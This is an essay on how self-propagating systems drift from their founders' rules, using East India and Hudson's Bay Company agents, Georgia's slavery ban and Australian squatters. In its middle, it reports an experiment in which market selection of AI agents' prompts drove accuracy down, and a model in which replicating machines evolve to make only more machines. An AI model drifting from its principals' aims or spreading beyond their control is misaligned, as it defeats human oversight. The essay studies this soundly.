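# The economics of self-propagating systems, from settler colonies to autonomous AI agents

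## What a self-propagating system is and why its founder's purpose can be lost

A self-propagating system gathers resources and uses them to make working copies of itself. One example is a frontier settlement whose grown children leave to start a new one. A factory on the Moon that dug up ore and built a second factory would be another. The founder is the person or body that launches the first copy and sets its purpose. Such a system appeals to a founder because paying for one copy yields many. But the founder chooses, instructs and equips only the first copy, and every later copy gets its purpose through one or more earlier copies.

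A system is self-propagating if each copy it makes can make further copies. Growth alone is not enough. A town grows when it gains inhabitants, and a bakery chain grows when its head office opens ten shops a year, but the shops do not open shops. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study, includes this condition in a proposal for a lunar factory whose duplicates "would themselves be capable of further replication." The same volume repeats an old objection to the idea of self-replicating machines, that an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars will ever make an assembly line. The example illustrates the difference between production and propagation well, though it does not show that machines cannot replicate.

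A copy is any new working unit, whether a settlement, an outlet, a machine or a running AI agent. A lineage is a first copy and all its descendants. The founding rules are the purposes and limits that the founder gives the first copy and wants every later copy to keep. Fidelity is how exactly a copy reproduces what it came from. Drift is a lasting departure from the founding rules in later copies, for better or worse.

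The cases differ a good deal in kind:

- Chartered trading companies are history. From the seventeenth century, firms such as the English East India Company ran trading posts months of sailing away from their directors. Profits from old posts helped to pay for new ones, though the directors usually kept a say in where those went.
- Frontier settlements are history too, and the closest historical fit to the definition. Settlers took land, very often from people already living on it, and their children moved on to take more.
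- Franchises are both history and current business. A franchisor sells a local owner the right to run an outlet under its name and by its manual. The fit is looser, since an outlet rarely founds another outlet unaided.
- Replicating fabricators, machines that make their own parts, exist only in part. Engineers measure them by closure, the share of its own parts that a machine can make, by mass or by number. According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, there have been only a few engineering efforts towards a practical one.
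- Von Neumann probes exist only in models. They are imagined spacecraft that would fly to another star, mine its asteroids and build more probes. The name honours the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the logic of self-reproducing machines.
- AI agents, programs that use an AI model to pursue a task over many steps, exist and already do commercial work. To copy one means copying or getting access to its weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) and its agent files (the small text files that hold its identity, instructions and memory), which takes no ore and no smelter.

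Nobody should give results about probes the same weight as a colony's records, because the records are evidence of what people did, while the results follow from a modeller's assumptions.

### Doubling times

If every copy makes one more copy in a fixed time T, the number of copies doubles every T:

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

N0 is the number of copies at the start and t is the time since then. The best-known early value for T comes from Benjamin Franklin's 1751 essay on the British colonies in North America, *Observations Concerning the Increase of Mankind*. Land was cheap there, so people married young. Franklin estimated that the colonies had two marriages a year for every hundred people and eight births per marriage, both twice the European figures. Assuming that half the children survived to adulthood and that people married at about twenty, he concluded that the population must double at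 least every twenty years. Later in the essay he used a more cautious twenty-five. At that rate, a million English colonists would become sixteen million in a century, which he expected to exceed the population of England.

The economist Thomas Robert Malthus adopted Franklin's twenty-five years as his rule for how fast any population doubles when nothing checks it. The figure is rough. Franklin believed that scarcely 80,000 people had crossed the sea to produce that million, in little more than a hundred years. A rise from 80,000 to a million is about 3.6 doublings. That is one every 27 or 28 years if all the migrants landed on the first day, and somewhat faster given that they arrived over time, so his numbers are roughly consistent. But according to *Causes and consequences of population growth*, Franklin very likely underestimated immigration, and more immigrants would mean slower natural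 increase. In a later pamphlet, reprinted in *Essays of Benjamin Franklin*, he stood by twenty-five years for the northern colonies even without newcomers, citing the governors' returns to the Board of Trade in London. His million also left out Native American and Black people, as *Benjamin Franklin and Exponential Growth* points out, so "about 25 years" is a fair round number for only part of the population.

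A system that doubled every three days, a rate chosen only for illustration, would grow from one copy to 1,024 in a month and to more than a million in two months. Settlers at Franklin's rate would need 250 years to grow a thousandfold.

The faster a system copies itself, the larger it grows before its founder can correct a mistake. Suppose that bad news from a colony and the order sent in reply spend a total of four months at sea. A settler population grows by just under 1 percent in that time, so the order reaches nearly the same colony that the report described. A system that doubles every three days would double forty times, producing about a trillion copies for every one at the start. A real system would run out of some resource before then. As Franklin put it, plants and animals face no bound except "their crowding and interfering with each other's means of subsistence." For a copy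 that has to cover its own costs, the limit is a break-even condition, meaning that its expected revenue must at least equal its running cost.

Doubling also moves the typical copy further from the founder. After ten doublings there are 1,024 copies, and the founder launched only one of them. If every copy makes one more in each period, the average copy is five copying steps from the original and the most distant is ten.

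### The founder as principal

Economists have a general account of what goes wrong when one party acts for another. The party that delegates a task is the principal, and the party that carries it out is the agent. An agent in this sense need not be software; a ship's captain is one. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) lays out the standard set-up, in which the principal announces a payment rule and the agent then chooses an action that affects them both. Problems arise mainly when the agent knows things the principal doesn't, and Arrow divided this inequality of information into two types.

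With hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does. A patient, for example, cannot check how diligent a physician has been. The result is only a partial guide because luck also affects it, so patients sometimes die under careful doctors and recover under careless ones. If results depended only on effort, the principal could infer the effort from the result and the problem would disappear.

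With hidden information, the principal may see the agent's action and still be unable to judge it, because the agent knows something the principal does not. Arrow's example is a planned economy in which each factory knows its own capacity and has reason to understate it, since a low target is easier to meet. Founders have the same problem when a colony's governor writes home that the soil will not bear the crop they wanted, because they cannot tell whether the report is true.

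Paying by results helps with hidden action, but it has drawbacks. Landlords have long taken a share of the crop instead of paying wages, because a share rewards work that nobody can watch, but it also leaves a poor tenant exposed to the weather. Payment by results also draws effort towards whatever the principal can measure. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) on the work that won Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström the economics prize, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creativity and independent thinking, and a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, a founder who rewards copies for growth should expect them to grow and perhaps to do less of everything else.

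Contracts also leave some matters open. Arrow observed that it is costly to state a complicated contract, understand it and verify which of its terms apply, so real contracts stay simple. People also can't foresee many future cases. It therefore matters who may decide what the contract leaves open, a power that Hart, in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, called residual control rights. He studied how to allocate these rights well, sometimes all to one owner and sometimes split among several. A distant founder can formally hold all of them while the person on the spot exercises them daily.

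*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) applies this reasoning to software. A designer who specifies goals for an AI agent is like a principal with an incomplete contract, and cannot be sure what the resulting system is pursuing.

In the textbook set-up, the principal sets the terms for every agent, even when there are many, as Arrow allowed. In a self-propagating system, the founder sets terms only once. The first copy then becomes, in effect, the principal of the second, with its own gaps in knowledge and perhaps its own interests, and the same happens with each later copy.

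### Four causes of drift

Drift has four main causes: agents use their discretion, local payoffs reward breaking the rules, copying introduces errors, and selection favours variants that spread. Several can act at once, and they require different remedies.

Discretion is the mildest way a system can depart from its founder's purpose. Somebody has to decide the cases that the founding rules do not cover, and if later copies treat a decision as precedent, it becomes a rule that the founder never made. This can happen without bad faith, and it is not always a loss, since the agent on the spot often knows more than the founder.

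A founder's purpose can also be lost when a rule is clear but local actors gain by breaking it. Georgia's founders banned slavery, but many settlers wanted the profits of slave labour. Clearer wording doesn't solve this problem, so the founder has to change the incentives or catch and punish violations.

Copying errors require no motive. In von Neumann's simplest design, as Freitas and Gilbreath describe it, a machine moves about in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a memory tape. It picks up parts, tests each one, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones until it has built a duplicate. Then it copies its tape onto the duplicate's blank tape and switches the duplicate on. An error in copying the tape can pass to all of the duplicate's descendants, whereas a badly fitted part spoils only one machine. Differences that the founder orders are not errors or drift. The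 NASA group, for example, wanted later factories to be improved or enlarged by remote control as human requirements changed.

Selection is the spread of some variants over others because they survive or copy faster. Selection and local payoffs both involve rewards, but selection works even if nobody responds to the reward or knows that it exists. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that isolates this effect. Twenty AI agents, all running on the same model, answered arithmetic problems for twenty-five rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to each agent. Every answer earned 100 units of currency. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt, and the experimenters replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt.

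In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing but each token of output (a word or piece of a word) cost one unit, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. Agents that worked through a sum in writing tended to get it right, but they used more tokens and went broke. The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory between rounds, so temptation cannot explain the result. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, all the surviving prompts descended from just one of the original twenty.

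Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version with no market, in which they removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. This isolates the effect of rewording. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent, but the change varied too much across ten runs to rule out chance. If the effect is real, copying made the agents more careful, while selection in the token market had a much stronger effect in the opposite direction. Someone who saw only the market version's final accuracy of 10 percent could not tell that there were two causes.

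*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models how far selection can go when owners try to resist it. Machines in the model split their output between consumer goods and new machines, and each new machine inherits the software of the one that made it. Occasionally an error produces a machine that puts slightly too much of its output into new machines. If buyers can read the software perfectly, such machines fetch low prices, firms use fewer of them and the variant dies out. If buyers have only a noisy signal of performance, however precise, the variant spreads. As the deviation gets smaller, its reproductive advantage shrinks, but the market's ability to penalise it shrinks much faster. Small deviations therefore accumulate, and in the model's only stable outcome machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

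That theorem describes an economy in which only prices restrain the machines, and nobody can recall or forbid one. The experiment has the opposite limitation, because the researchers did all the copying themselves. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, use a distinction that applies here, between "breeder" settings, where humans control reproduction, and open "ecosystem" settings. They ask for measurable thresholds to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls. Researchers disagree about how close AI is to the open kind. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who drew the distinction and wrote *Reply to Boudry* (2026), agree with their critic Boudry that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat, but Boudry thinks they overstate how close it is.

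### Whose intention, and at whose cost

Drift is a departure from what the founder intended, and the founder may have intended something bad. Fidelity to the founder's rules is therefore good only if the rules are worth keeping. In his essay, Franklin wrote that Native Americans, having large tracts, were "easily prevailed on" to give up land. He complained that German immigrants would soon "Germanize" Pennsylvania, and he wanted to keep Black people out of America. Franklin did not found Pennsylvania, but if its founding rules had been his, the colony's later mixture of peoples would count as both drift and an improvement.

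A lineage can also follow its rules perfectly and still do great damage to people who never agreed to them. Arrow extended the terms "principal" and "agent" to such cases. In a car collision, he called the driver who does the damage the agent and the victim the principal, and with pollution he made society the principal, though he admitted this was an odd use of language. It is odd because the victim never hired the driver, set no payment rule and had no chance to refuse. People whose land a settlement took, and people whom settlers enslaved, were in that position to an extreme degree. Their losses do not appear in a comparison between what the founder wanted and what the founder got.

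## Controlling distant agents in the chartered trading companies

Charles II chartered the Hudson's Bay Company in 1670 to trade for furs around Hudson Bay in northern Canada. The company ran its posts on one exchange of letters a year. *Masters and Servants* (Stephen, 2006) quotes instructions that the company's London committee wrote mostly in May or June, and replies that its managers in the Bay wrote mostly in August or September, before the supply ships went home. A manager who reported a theft in September got his answer the following summer, or the summer after that if the committee wanted more information before deciding.

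Orders could arrive after the facts had changed, or not at all. Stephen (2009), in *Covenant Servants*, describes how the committee promoted James Walker to second-in-command at Port Nelson in 1684. The governor there sent him home for quarrelling, on the same ship that had brought news of the promotion. In 1682 the committee had promoted a warehouse-keeper, Thomas Phipps, and within weeks suspected him of ties to an expedition that meant to break its monopoly. It wrote to remove him, but the ship carrying the letter was lost at sea. Phipps stayed, returning employees spoke well of him, and in 1685 the committee gave him command of Port Nelson.

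The English East India Company, founded in 1600 with a monopoly of English trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope, found its agents even harder to control. According to Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, its ships and posts were often 6,000 miles, or six to eight months, from any central authority, and years could pass between a report of misconduct and a punishment. The directors also depended on ships' officers to carry home the factors' reports (factors were the merchants who ran the posts), and men who had spent months together at close quarters had ample opportunity to agree on a story.

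Employees were most tempted by private trade, meaning trade on their own account using the company's goods, ships or privileges. For most of the Hudson's Bay Company's first century, its men could send home beaver skins they had trapped themselves, which let them pass off skins they had bought as ones they had trapped. The opportunities in Asia were much larger. A captain could buy cotton at Surat in western India, sell it at Batavia (now Jakarta), buy something else there and keep trading this way for a year, using a ship his company had hired and a crew it was paying.

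### A condition for honesty

A simple condition shows when an employee who cares only about money will stay honest:

g × d < p × V

Here g is what he gains from cheating per year, d is the delay in years before London can discover the cheating and act on it, p is the chance that it does so, and V is the value of what he then loses. V includes any wages and bonds he forfeits, and how much more the job was worth to him than his next best job. The left side is what he collects before anyone can stop him, and the right side is his expected loss. The formula leaves out interest, conscience and the chance that he must hand back his profits.

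Suppose a factor can make £60 a year on the side by cheating his company. Discovery takes two years, and he has a one-in-two chance of being caught and losing £200. He cheats, because he gains £120 against an expected loss of £100. If the delay falls to one year, he gains only £60 against the same expected loss, so he stays honest. He would break even at a delay of twenty months.

A company's committee could not make ships sail twice as fast, but it could more easily raise the chance of catching a dishonest factor (p) or the amount he stood to lose (V). Doubling either has the same effect on his choice as halving the delay (d). With the same two-year delay, the hypothetical factor stays honest if he stands to lose more than £240, or if his chance of being caught rises above 60 percent. This assumes that the company has something to take from him, such as his job, which it can't take if he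 owns his post outright.

### The Hudson's Bay Company's methods

Historians long argued that such extreme delays left chartered companies unable to control their managers. Carlos and Nicholas (1990) disagreed in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, arguing that the Hudson's Bay Company understood its principal-agent problem and worked to reduce it with employment contracts, control systems and a social structure that suited its aims.

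The contracts mainly affected V. Stephen prints one from 1776, in which a nineteen-year-old surgeon named John Agnew signed on for three years at £40 a year. If he traded privately, he would forfeit all the wages due to him and owe £80 plus any damages. If the company still held all three years' pay, he would lose £200 before damages, or five years' salary. The contract also required him to report anyone else who traded privately, which raised p for everybody at the post.

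The Hudson's Bay Company also used rewards to control its employees. Anthony Henday, a labourer, signed on in 1757 for five years at £20, with a further £20 at the end if the company was satisfied with his behaviour. The chief factors, who were managers, got more, and the University of Oxford's *The Hudson's Bay Company* (2019) describes their generous yearly rewards as a way to discourage them from trading on the side.

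The company used its account books to control its agents. It priced all furs and trade goods in a single unit, the Made Beaver, equal to one prime beaver skin, so the committee in London could compare the goods it sent to a post with the furs that came back. *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* reports that the factory accounts even recorded the "overplus", the surplus a factor made by trading on better terms than the official rates. The committee also used cruder checks, such as inspecting private chests on their way out to two of its men in 1681.

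The workforce came increasingly from the Orkney Islands, off the north coast of Scotland. Carlos and Nicholas suggest that hiring Orkneymen may have eased tensions within small groups living in crowded quarters. Any such benefit was partly luck, since the company recruited in Orkney because wartime press gangs had made men scarce in London and the northern route was safer from the French. In the Bay, employees lived in what Stephen calls household-factories, each modelled on the British household of the time, with the manager as patriarch.

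These controls had gaps. The company took years to settle what it forbade. In 1672 it ordered its men not to trade in beaver, with loss of goods and wages as the penalty. Yet early in 1674 it let a new governor trade privately in everything except beaver, and it fined two seamen for some of their skins but let them keep the rest of their trade. It did not become consistently stricter until around 1680.

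George Geyer governed Port Nelson during the war with France. Men returning to London complained that he had hidden a great quantity of beaver to ship home for himself. The committee told him that it had "overlook't all", and paid him gratuities of £100 in 1690, 1691 and 1692, because it had lost its posts in James Bay to the French and could not spare him. So p depends on whether the company can replace an employee as well as on detection, and an irreplaceable one runs little risk even when London knows what he has done.

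### The dispute over how well it worked

In a later article, *Managing the Manager*, Carlos and Nicholas (1993) modeled the Hudson's Bay Company's agency problem and fitted the model to the company's records. They concluded that chartered companies did face a potential agency problem, but that the Hudson's Bay Company controlled its managers. This is better evidence than a list of rules, but it still depends on company records, and successful private traders took care to keep their dealings out of them.

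Carlos and Nicholas (1988), in *Giants of an Earlier Capitalism*, compared the chartered companies with modern multinationals, which need a hierarchy of managers to handle many transactions and systems to control those managers. Jones and Ville (1996), in *Efficient Transactors or Rent-Seeking Monopolists?*, replied that there was no specific evidence that such integrated companies had lower costs than individual traders. The alternative in their title is that the companies lived off "rents", meaning the extra profit from a legal monopoly. They also wrote that the histories of several companies, including the Hudson's Bay Company, contain plenty of evidence of "persistent opportunism".

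Carlos and Nicholas (1996) defended their position in *Theory and history*, published in the same volume of the *Journal of Economic History*, and Jones and Ville replied once more. Erikson and Bearman cite both sides for the shared judgement that smuggling and corruption trimmed a company's profits without seriously affecting how its trade worked.

Control and efficiency are separate matters, though the dispute tends to conflate them. A company can keep its managers honest and still cost more to run than a crowd of independent merchants, while a monopolist with dishonest managers can survive because nobody at home may legally undercut it. Profits aren't conclusive evidence of either control or efficiency. Wagner (2012), in *Managing To Compete*, found that the Hudson's Bay Company paid steady dividends from 1718 to 1782, typically a percentage point or two above the East India Company's.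 But he attributes the dividends to the rising price of beaver in London, and the company was losing market share to the French throughout the period.

The narrower claim, that the Hudson's Bay Company had a fair degree of control, seems better supported, but the company was an easy case. Stephen points out that it had no more than 100 men overseas until the 1730s, when the East India Company had close to 1,000 in India. Its posts were isolated, and its men had few chances to get rich there, so g was small.

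On the coast of West Africa g was anything but small. James Phipps, who went there for the Royal African Company in 1703, had heard from his father of a man who made £10,000 in five years at Accra. *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* itself concedes that the Royal African Company had a serious agency problem, because monitoring was difficult and agents could easily trade for themselves. (Phipps stayed nineteen years and left a little under £3,200.)

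### The East India Company and its captains

The East India Company allowed a good deal of private trade. It had at first tried to trade between Asian ports itself, as the Dutch did, but it was short of capital and formally left that trade to individuals in 1680. It also gave officers and seamen sizeable shares of the hold for their own goods on trips between those ports. The company needed such inducements because the pay was low and 15 to 20 percent of the men died each sailing season.

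Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, argues that letting employees trade for themselves helped make the company's contracts work. They used company resources for this trade while also trading for the company, and lost both if they were dismissed. In her account, private trade and dismissal kept employees to their contracts, while salaries and the bonds they gave before starting work served little purpose. Edward Barlow, a first mate who had to swear an oath and give such a bond in 1682, was similarly skeptical, writing "let their own consciences be the judge" of how people had kept the oath.

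Permitted trade raises V in the condition at little direct cost to the company. Suppose the invented factor's job also lets him trade privately, which is worth £150 to him. He now stands to lose £350, so his expected loss is £175, and he has reason to resist the £120 even with a two-year delay. But lawful trade makes unlawful trade easier to hide, which lowers p, and it takes up time that the company is paying for.

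Captains were harder to control than factors. The company leased its ships, and until the 1780s the owners could sell the captaincy as property that could be transferred or inherited, so the directors had limited power over who commanded. Many captains stretched their cargo privilege in ways the directors plainly considered misconduct. They lingered between Asian ports until they missed the season for sailing home, then spent the extra year trading for themselves.

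To measure how this affected the company's trade, Erikson and Bearman mapped which ports its ships linked, using records of 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833. Ships' logs did not label private trade, so they inferred it from the ships' movements. They counted a voyage as private if the ship stayed in the East longer than the average for its season and also returned to a port it had already visited, but they excluded simple shuttles between two ports. By this test, 288 of 1,070 voyages from 1680 to 1764 were private, just over a quarter.

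The captains' experience provides a check, since a man trading for himself had to know local customs, officials and bribes. Captains who already knew four or more of the regions on their route made 41 voyages, of which 27 (66%) counted as private, compared with 79 of 303 (26%) for captains who knew none. Some of those 79 were probably just late, because inexperienced captains missed the season more often.

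The two researchers then deleted the private voyages from the map, and the company's Asian network for 1712, 1720 and 1728 split into two disconnected pieces. To check that the split wasn't simply due to having fewer voyages, they instead deleted an equal number of other voyages to the same destinations, and the network held together better. They got the same result with 100 simulated networks for each four-year period. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to find new ports that later joined the company's network, which is about as close as the company came to propagating without orders.

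The test for private greed is partly circular, because the researchers picked out voyages that were long and looped between ports, and such voyages connect a network whatever the captain's motive. They matched the comparison voyages on destination but not on length or number of stops. The evidence is therefore solid that long, wandering voyages joined up the company's markets. The claim that private greed was the cause depends on how well the test identifies greed, though the experience figures and the directors' complaints give it some support.

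Those complaints also count against the idea that the directors in London had planned it all. The directors kept urging captains to hurry and offered bonuses to punctual ones. They owed the shipowners a fee for every late return, and these fees may have taken up to 36 percent of profits in a sailing season. They tolerated private trade but tried to prevent the delays that came with it, and for some eighty years they mostly failed. Their control recovered after about 1760, when more ships went to fewer ports, and by the 1780s they had reformed the sale of captaincies.

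The Dutch East India Company took the opposite approach and did worse in the long run. It barred its employees from sharing in the trade between Asian ports and set up a headquarters at Batavia to watch them. This shortened the delay in communication, but the officials at Batavia were themselves distant agents. They siphoned off profits, concentrated on existing income and failed to pursue direct trade with China. Erikson and Bearman conclude that looser control served the English company better. Distance weakened its directors' control without ending it, and some of what employees did outside that control made the company stronger than obedience would have.

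The captains' deviations could still harm other people. Henry Kent, one of the captains in the study, was the first on record to take a company ship to Tamborneo, a port on or near Borneo. On his last voyage in command of the *Dragon*, which began in 1752, he spent months on Madagascar exchanging guns, ammunition and alcohol for supplies and enslaved people. He took 74 captives aboard, put down a small revolt among them, and collected 71 more from another ship. The company was not officially in the slave trade at the time. Kent missed his sailing season, which delayed the company by a year. The captives' fate is unknown.

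## Local profit against founding rules in frontier settlement

A chartered company could dismiss an agent whom it caught trading for himself, but a settler had no job to lose. He lived off his own land and expected his children to farm more of it, so a founder who wanted him to give up a profitable practice needed some other way to make him comply. The founders of Georgia, the last of the thirteen British colonies that became the United States, tried to use the terms on which they granted land.

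### Georgia's founding rules

George II chartered Georgia in 1732 and put Trustees in charge for about twenty years, after which the Crown would take over. According to Davis's *Economic Regulations of Georgia 1733-1743* (1939), they aimed to relieve poor people in Britain, increase British trade and protect South Carolina from attack. No Trustee could take land for himself. The Trustees pictured a colony of small farmers who worked their own land, raised silkworms and served as soldiers when needed.

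The usual grant was fifty acres. The settler had to arrive within a year, clear the land and plant a hundred white mulberry trees to feed silkworms. He could not sell, lease or mortgage the land without permission, and only a male heir could inherit it. A settler who paid his own way and brought six servants could have five hundred acres, the most the Trustees could grant one person. They regarded each lot as support for one soldier. If daughters inherited, the garrison would lose men, and marriages would merge small lots into estates.

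The Trustees also banned rum and slavery. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Slavery in Colonial Georgia*, they did not object to slavery in principle, but it did not fit a colony of people living by their own work. Slavery was also a military risk. Spain held Florida and offered freedom in return for military service, so Africans enslaved in Georgia would have good reason to help a Spanish attack.

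The Trustees' ban became law in 1735, under a title that gave its purpose as making the colony "more defensible". The encyclopedia calls the law an Act of the House of Commons, but British History Online's *Index of Places and Things* (1953) lists it, along with the rum law, among Acts marked "referred" and then "confirmed", which suggests the Trustees wrote it and the Crown approved it. Either way, the settlers could not repeal it themselves.

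### How the ban on slavery fell

South Carolina's planters, across the Savannah River from Georgia, were growing rich on rice that enslaved people cultivated. Georgia's Trustees saw that their settlers might prefer to live there. In July 1733, within the colony's first year, they asked that South Carolina's governor be instructed to refuse land to anyone who deserted Georgia.

By the late 1730s some of those who stayed were campaigning to bring South Carolina's system to Georgia. Their leaders were Patrick Tailfer, a Lowland Scot, and Thomas Stephens, whose father was the Trustees' secretary in the colony. They sent petitions and published pamphlets arguing that nobody could prosper in Georgia without slaves. They claimed that Africans coped better with the climate, and pointed to South Carolina's profits. The Trustees called them "malcontents" and repeated the original reasons for the ban.

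Some settlers wanted to keep the ban on slavery, at least for a time, despite the same prospect of profit. In 1738, Highland Scots at Darien petitioned in support of the ban, and Pastor Johann Martin Boltzius did the same for the Salzburgers, German-speaking Protestant refugees at Ebenezer. Davis reports that the Darien settlers collectively protested against the land rules that same year, so they were not simply deferring to authority.

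The Trustees relaxed the land rules first. Leading settlers threatened to leave because the restrictions on their land kept them from borrowing outside the colony. The Trustees rejected a petition for full ownership and rebuked the magistrates behind it, but in March 1739 they let daughters inherit. A regiment had arrived by then, so the Trustees no longer needed a soldier from every lot. Davis thinks the unpopular land policy may also have slowed population growth, which would have reduced the supply of soldiers the policy was meant to secure.

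The Trustees relied on the House of Commons to pay for settling and defending Georgia, so Stephens then lobbied members in London to make the funds conditional on allowing slavery. He had little success at first, because the Trustees had influence in Parliament, and Parliament was willing to pay for a barrier against Spain.

That argument collapsed in 1742, when James Oglethorpe, the Trustee who led the colony in person, defeated the Spanish at the Battle of Bloody Marsh. He then returned to England and gradually lost interest in Georgia. The Earl of Egmont, another leading Trustee, was in failing health. With nobody pressing for the ban on slavery, settlers and their South Carolinian sympathisers smuggled in enslaved Africans, mainly through the Augusta area.

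Trying to save part of their plan, the Trustees consulted their officials about terms that would keep the ratio of Black to white people lower than in South Carolina, then asked the Commons to permit slavery from 1 January 1751. Their charter expired in 1752. In 1755 the planters who now dominated Georgia's government replaced the slave code the Trustees had agreed to with one virtually identical to South Carolina's.

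Georgia had fewer than 500 enslaved people in 1750 and about 18,000 in 1775. Their number doubled roughly every five years, compared with the twenty-five years Franklin gave for the colonial population. The growth came from planters bringing in and buying people rather than from births. From the mid-1760s, planters bought captives directly from Africa, mainly from Angola, Sierra Leone and the Gambia. Most of these people did heavy work in the rice fields. They had no legal right to a private life, and many resisted by running away.

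The Trustees had a stronger threat than most founders because they could take back a settler's land grant if he broke its conditions. They warned one man who had left the colony that he would lose his land unless he returned within six months. But they needed settlers, and evicting many slaveholders would have emptied the farms they were trying to fill. The Hudson's Bay Company had the same difficulty with George Geyer, because it needed him too much to replace him.

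Some of the change came from settlers who had accepted the Trustees' terms and then turned against them, but much of it came from newcomers replacing them. South Carolinian planters arrived with more wealth than the original settlers, and within twenty years about sixty planters owned roughly half of the colony's enslaved population. Even if every original settler had stayed loyal to the ban on slavery, the newcomers would have outgrown them, because growing rice with enslaved labor earned them the money to buy more land and more people. This looks more like selection for slaveholding planters than original settlers giving in to temptation, and it in effect reproduced South Carolina's plantation system in Georgia.

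The Trustees seem to have meant the ban on slavery, since they sought a law, turned down petitions for a decade and gave way only when smuggling had already made the ban ineffective. But their case for it relied heavily on the Spanish threat. When that threat receded, they still wanted a colony of small farmers, but few people with power in London or Georgia did. Georgia is therefore a fairly clear case of drift. Keeping the rule would have spared thousands of people, although the Trustees had not adopted it for their sake.

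Virginia had departed from its founders' plans more than a century earlier. The Virginia Company of London, which founded Jamestown in 1607, hoped for varied products such as glass, iron, silk and wine. John Rolfe began growing a saleable tobacco there in about 1612, and the colonists soon planted little else for export. James I loathed smoking, and officials repeatedly tried to limit the crop, but the Crown also collected duty on every cargo, and nothing else the colony made sold nearly as well. The colonists had departed from the founders' hopes more than from any firm rule.

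### Settling beyond the permitted line

Founders also tried to limit where settlers could go. After the Seven Years' War, George III issued the Proclamation of 1763, which barred colonists from settling west of the Appalachian watershed and ordered those already there to leave. It also banned private purchases of land from Native nations. Britain had just faced a rising under the Odawa leader Pontiac and wanted to avoid another expensive frontier war.

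Colonists crossed the Proclamation line anyway, and when soldiers drove some of them out of the upper Ohio valley, they came back. George Washington, who was seeking land there, called the Proclamation "a temporary expedient to quiet the minds of the Indians" in a 1767 letter. He stood to gain if this was true, but the text gave him some support, since the king had reserved the western lands only "for the present". In 1768 British officials negotiated treaties that moved the boundary west. The government seems to have wanted orderly expansion at a time it chose, so the settlers defied its timetable more than its ultimate purpose.

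Australia has a fuller record of how trespass became a legal right. People first occupied land without permission, then put money into it, gained political influence and finally got the government to recognise their claim.

In 1826 the governor of New South Wales, Ralph Darling, drew "limits of location" beyond which nobody could take up land. An order of October 1829, reprinted in *Select Documents in Australian History 1788-1850*, fixed them around Nineteen Counties covering 34,505 square miles, a little more than the area of Ireland. The British government mainly wanted to save money. *The Colonization of Australia (1829-42)* (Mills, 1915) explains that a commission had advised that distant settlements meant more officials and more expense.

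Sheep farmers ignored these limits. Wool was the colony's main source of wealth, and growing flocks needed fresh pasture. By 1834 the new governor, Richard Bourke, was reporting flocks far beyond the boundary to the north, south and south-west. The people who grazed them became known as squatters, and included rich, well-connected men as well as poor ones.

An Act of 1833 let Bourke appoint commissioners to stop the trespass. According to Museums of History NSW's *Squatters and Graziers*, thirteen men served part-time before the system changed, and the Act had little or no effect. In 1834 the Colonial Office, the London department in charge of colonies, refused an offer to buy land at Twofold Bay, south of the limits. It also refused to sell land to the Henty family at Portland Bay, on the coast of what is now Victoria. The Hentys stayed there and kept petitioning.

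In 1835 John Batman sailed from Van Diemen's Land (now Tasmania) to Port Phillip, the site of Melbourne, and made a treaty with Aboriginal people for some 600,000 acres. His associates moved in with their livestock. Bourke declared the treaty void and the settlers trespassers, but he also wrote to London against the policy of confining settlement that he was enforcing. He argued that confining the flocks would be "a perverse rejection of the bounty of Providence", and that he could not do it anyway. In April 1836 Lord Glenelg, the minister responsible, agreed to sell land there, and even wondered whether the trespassers had begun "undertakings which deliberate reflection would have recommended".

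That year Bourke legalised squatting elsewhere beyond the limits through a licence costing £10 a year. Under regulations of 1839, anyone grazing without a licence faced a fine of up to £10 for a first offence, £20 for a second and £50 after that. A committee of the colony's legislature later put the net return on a sheep at sixpence to a shilling a year, so a flock of 4,000 earned £100 to £200. A first fine would not have deterred the flock's owner even if he had been certain to pay it. The licence worked better because he wanted to occupy the land lawfully, and it let him do so for £10 a year, the same amount as the maximum first fine.

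The 1839 regulations also required anyone taking up a new station (a grazing property) to get a licence first. Proposals to register AI copies in advance would similarly require approval before the copies run. Museums of History NSW's *Commissioners of Crown Lands guide* records that the government created a Border Police under the commissioners' control the same year. By then the government was regulating the spread of settlement rather than trying to stop it. Governor George Gipps wrote in 1840 that one might as well try to keep the Arabs of the desert inside a circle drawn on the sand as try to confine the settlers.

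The squatters put most of their money into livestock, which they could move only if there was grass elsewhere, and into the stations themselves. They spent little on buildings or fences because the government might sell the land to someone else, and Gipps found them living in bark huts. Men commonly paid £100 to £500 for a right of occupation that legally lasted one year. They were paying for future recognition of their claims, which nobody had promised them, and once they had paid, they had a strong reason to demand it.

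The squatters also had the means to demand it. In April 1844 Gipps announced that each station would need its own £10 licence, and that large stations would pay extra. He had good grounds, since among the squatters who called a meeting to protest, the three largest occupiers held 305,920 acres for the same fees that the three smallest paid for 13,440. The meeting, held in Sydney, condemned the charge as unconstitutional and the yearly licence as ruinously insecure. Several members of the colony's legislature proposed or seconded resolutions, one of which declared that the merchants supported the squatters. The squatters founded a Pastoral Association and petitioned the Queen and Parliament. According to Gipps, one speaker, Benjamin Boyd, claimed that he held a freehold for as long as he paid his £10.

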